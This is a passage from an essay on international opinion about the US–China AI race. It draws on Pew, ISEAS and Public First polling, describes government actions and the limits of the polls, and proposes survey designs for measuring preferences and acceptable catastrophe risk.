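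People may think worst of whichever power can most easily hurt them, although Indonesians, Malaysians and Pakistanis live near China and like it. If the pattern does hold, these opinions are a poor guide to how people would view a country with a decisive lead in AI, because that country could hurt people anywhere. Peruvians who have never had to worry about the Chinese navy, for example, might come to think worse of China if it had such a lead.

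Each year the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks about 2,000 Southeast Asian officials, academics, business people and others whether the region should choose China or the United States if it had to align with one. A narrow majority, never more than about 52 per cent, chose China in 2024, the United States in 2025 and China again in 2026. Some countries are much less evenly divided. In 2025 about 86 per cent of Filipino respondents chose the United States and 72 per cent of Indonesian respondents chose China. When ISEAS offered other strategies, the most popular was to strengthen the region's own unity so it could resist pressure from both powers.

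### Trust to regulate AI

Pew has come closest to asking who should lead in AI. In early 2025 it asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 55 per cent trusted their own country, 53 per cent the EU, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China.

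Those medians combine America's allies with everyone else. The table separates 15 countries that have defence treaties with the United States, through NATO or in Asia and the Pacific, from eight third countries: Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa. It also shows general opinion in 2026, which Pew measured in 17 treaty allies and 18 third countries and territories. Israel, a close partner without a defence treaty, is in neither group.

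| Median share | American allies | Third countries |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the United States to regulate AI (2025) | 34% | 52% |
| Trust China to regulate AI (2025) | 23% | 48% |
| Trust the EU to regulate AI (2025) | 54% | 43% |
| Favourable view of the United States (2026) | 33% | 41% |
| Favourable view of China (2026) | 40% | 62% |

People in third countries trusted the United States more than its own allies did, but they trusted China almost as much. In Kenya, 62 per cent trusted the United States and 61 per cent China, and in Nigeria 79 per cent trusted each. Indians, however, strongly preferred the United States (64 to 27 per cent), and Mexicans preferred China (38 to 24 per cent).

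In all of the eight third countries except India, more people trusted China than the EU. This result is harder to reconcile with a preference for democratic control, because the EU's members are democracies and it has passed the most detailed AI law of the three.

People can trust a country to regulate AI effectively without wanting it to lead. Someone might expect the Chinese Communist Party to regulate AI very effectively because it can give any company orders, and dread a Chinese lead for the same reason. Many respondents also knew little about the subject. Almost half of Kenyans had heard nothing about AI, so they probably answered from their general opinion of each country. In Turkey, 57 per cent of people who liked the United States trusted it on AI, compared with 12 per cent of those who didn't.

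In 2026 Pew again asked people whether they trusted China, the United States and the EU to regulate AI. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that across seven middle-income countries, a median of 43 per cent trusted China, 35 per cent the United States and 34 per cent the EU. China came first in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. The Chinese state broadcaster reported the result under the headline *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (CGTN, 2026). Pew's 2025 survey didn't include any of those five places, so comparing the two years' medians doesn't show whether opinions changed.

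In June 2026 the consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. In 11 of those countries, people thought China was ahead in AI but trusted it less. The Next Web reports that more than three-quarters of respondents wanted their data to stay in their own country, which suggests that many would rather not depend on either China or the United States.

### What governments have said and done

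Third-country governments mostly avoid taking sides. In February 2026 India hosted an international AI summit in New Delhi, the first in its series held in a developing country. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration supporting wider access to AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that a handful of countries must not decide AI's future. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said "We totally reject global governance of AI" and urged other countries to build on American technology. At the summit, India called for shared access and also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of chips and other things the AI industry needs.

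In February 2026, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 experts to a new scientific panel on AI. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and many American allies voted in favour. The panel can't inspect a lab or stop a training run, so the vote doesn't show that the governments that voted in favour would accept joint control if it limited what they could do themselves.

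China has tried to fill the gap left by the United States. In July 2026 the leaders of Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Thailand attended its annual AI conference in Shanghai, according to *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026). The paper argues that the Trump administration's contempt for alliances gave China this opportunity. Cambodia and Kazakhstan don't hold competitive elections, so their leaders' attendance is weak evidence of what their citizens want.

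Several governments are funding their own AI. India has committed about $1.2 billion over five years, and in 2024 Brazil announced a plan worth about $4 billion over four. A large American technology company spends far more on data centres in a single year. India's programme also still depends heavily on Nvidia chips. In 2025 Singapore's national AI programme, which builds models for Southeast Asian languages, based a new one on Alibaba's Qwen after earlier work with American models. Singapore can keep its copy of Qwen, whereas foreigners lost access to Anthropic's best models overnight in June 2026.

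Governments don't always choose their AI suppliers freely. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system running on Huawei chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later, after an American official publicly drew attention to it. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. These decisions reflect Washington's influence and don't show that Malaysians or Emiratis want it to have more.

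Kenya has taken help from both Chinese and American companies. Huawei helped build its national data centre, and in 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion data centre there that would run on geothermal power. As long as China and the United States compete to supply it, the Kenyan government has its own reason not to want either far ahead in AI.

### How much weight the answers deserve

Pew's medians give every country equal weight, so Singapore's six million people count for as much as India's 1.46 billion. An impartial judge would give every person equal weight. Weighted by population, about 42 per cent of people in the 18 third countries and territories in the 2026 survey like the United States and 47 per cent like China, a much smaller gap than between the medians of 41 and 62. India accounts for most of the change, and without it the figures are 39 and 67. Indians aren't neutral,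 though, after the 2020 border clash with China.

Recent events also affect the answers. In Australia in 2025, 53 per cent of people on the political right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15 per cent on the left. Many respondents were probably judging Trump. Such opinions can recover quickly. After Joe Biden replaced Trump in 2021, the median share of people with a favourable view of the United States across 12 countries rose from 34 to 62 per cent within a year. One year of poor ratings is therefore weak evidence about democracies in general, but it is better evidence about an American lead in the next two or three years, because the present administration would be in charge of it.

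Some respondents may hide what they think because they live under governments that punish criticism. Censorship can also mislead people who answer honestly. American journalists report their own government's abuses worldwide, but reporters can seldom work freely in Xinjiang. In Mexico, 35 per cent of people told Pew that the Chinese government respected its people's freedoms, and only 20 per cent said the same of the American government. Those answers are hard to defend as a description of the two countries. The Mexicans may have been thinking of how the United States treats immigrants, or simply expressing anger at it.

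Even well-informed people can be wrong about what would be good for them. A Kenyan may like China because it built a railway and the United States because it paid for HIV treatment, but she can't infer from either experience how either country would behave without a rival. The polls undermine the claim that people abroad would welcome American leadership because they value democracy, but they don't show whether an American lead would be better for those people.

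### Questions that pollsters could ask

No large survey seems to have asked people in third countries to choose between an American lead in AI, a Chinese lead and the alternatives. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked Americans how important it was for their country to be the world leader in AI, and 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats thought it important.

A good survey would ask people in third countries to rank at least five futures: the United States far ahead, China far ahead, the two roughly level, the two jointly controlling the most capable AI, and an international body controlling it with a seat for the respondent's country. The researchers would have to explain who could inspect the systems and who could switch them off. Joint control by Washington and Beijing might not appeal to a Kenyan, because two powers that agreed could ignore her country more easily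 than two rivals could.

Asking people to rank the options matters because a choice between two countries can leave out a compromise that most people would accept. Suppose 40 per cent of Kenyans ranked an American lead first, 35 per cent a Chinese lead and 25 per cent joint control. Suppose also that everyone who wanted a single leader ranked joint control second. An American lead would have the most first choices, but people would prefer joint control to an American lead by 60 per cent to 40, and to a Chinese lead by 65 to 35.

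Researchers could separate views about regime type from views about the current president by asking some respondents to imagine the present American administration in charge and others to imagine a future one with better relations with their country. They could protect people under repressive governments with a list experiment, in which respondents say how many statements they agree with but not which ones. Half of them get a list with one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with it.

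The survey should also ask how much danger people would accept. Health economists measure how bad an illness is by asking patients what risk of death they would run for a certain cure. Pollsters could similarly ask a Kenyan what chance of an AI catastrophe she would accept to replace a certain Chinese lead with a certain American one. If a catastrophe is worth 0 to her, the highest chance she should accept is:

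Highest acceptable chance = 1 − V_A / V_D

As before, V_A and V_D are the values to her of an authoritarian and a democratic lead. With the worked example's values of 55 and 60, she would accept a danger of up to about 8.3 per cent. But racing in that example cut the chance of an authoritarian lead from 30 to 10 per cent, and for that she would accept only about 1.6 percentage points of added danger. If real Kenyans gave much higher answers, racing would be easier to justify to them.

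Some might instead accept danger because they want the benefits of AI sooner, whoever builds it. A Kenyan might expect it to bring better medicine, for example. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, with high levels of worry in Western ones. Researchers would therefore need to ask separately how soon people want AI. They should also check that people have understood the numbers, for instance by describing a 1 per cent risk to half the respondents and a 5 per cent risk to the rest. If both halves were equally willing to race, a government couldn't learn from the answers how much danger they would accept.
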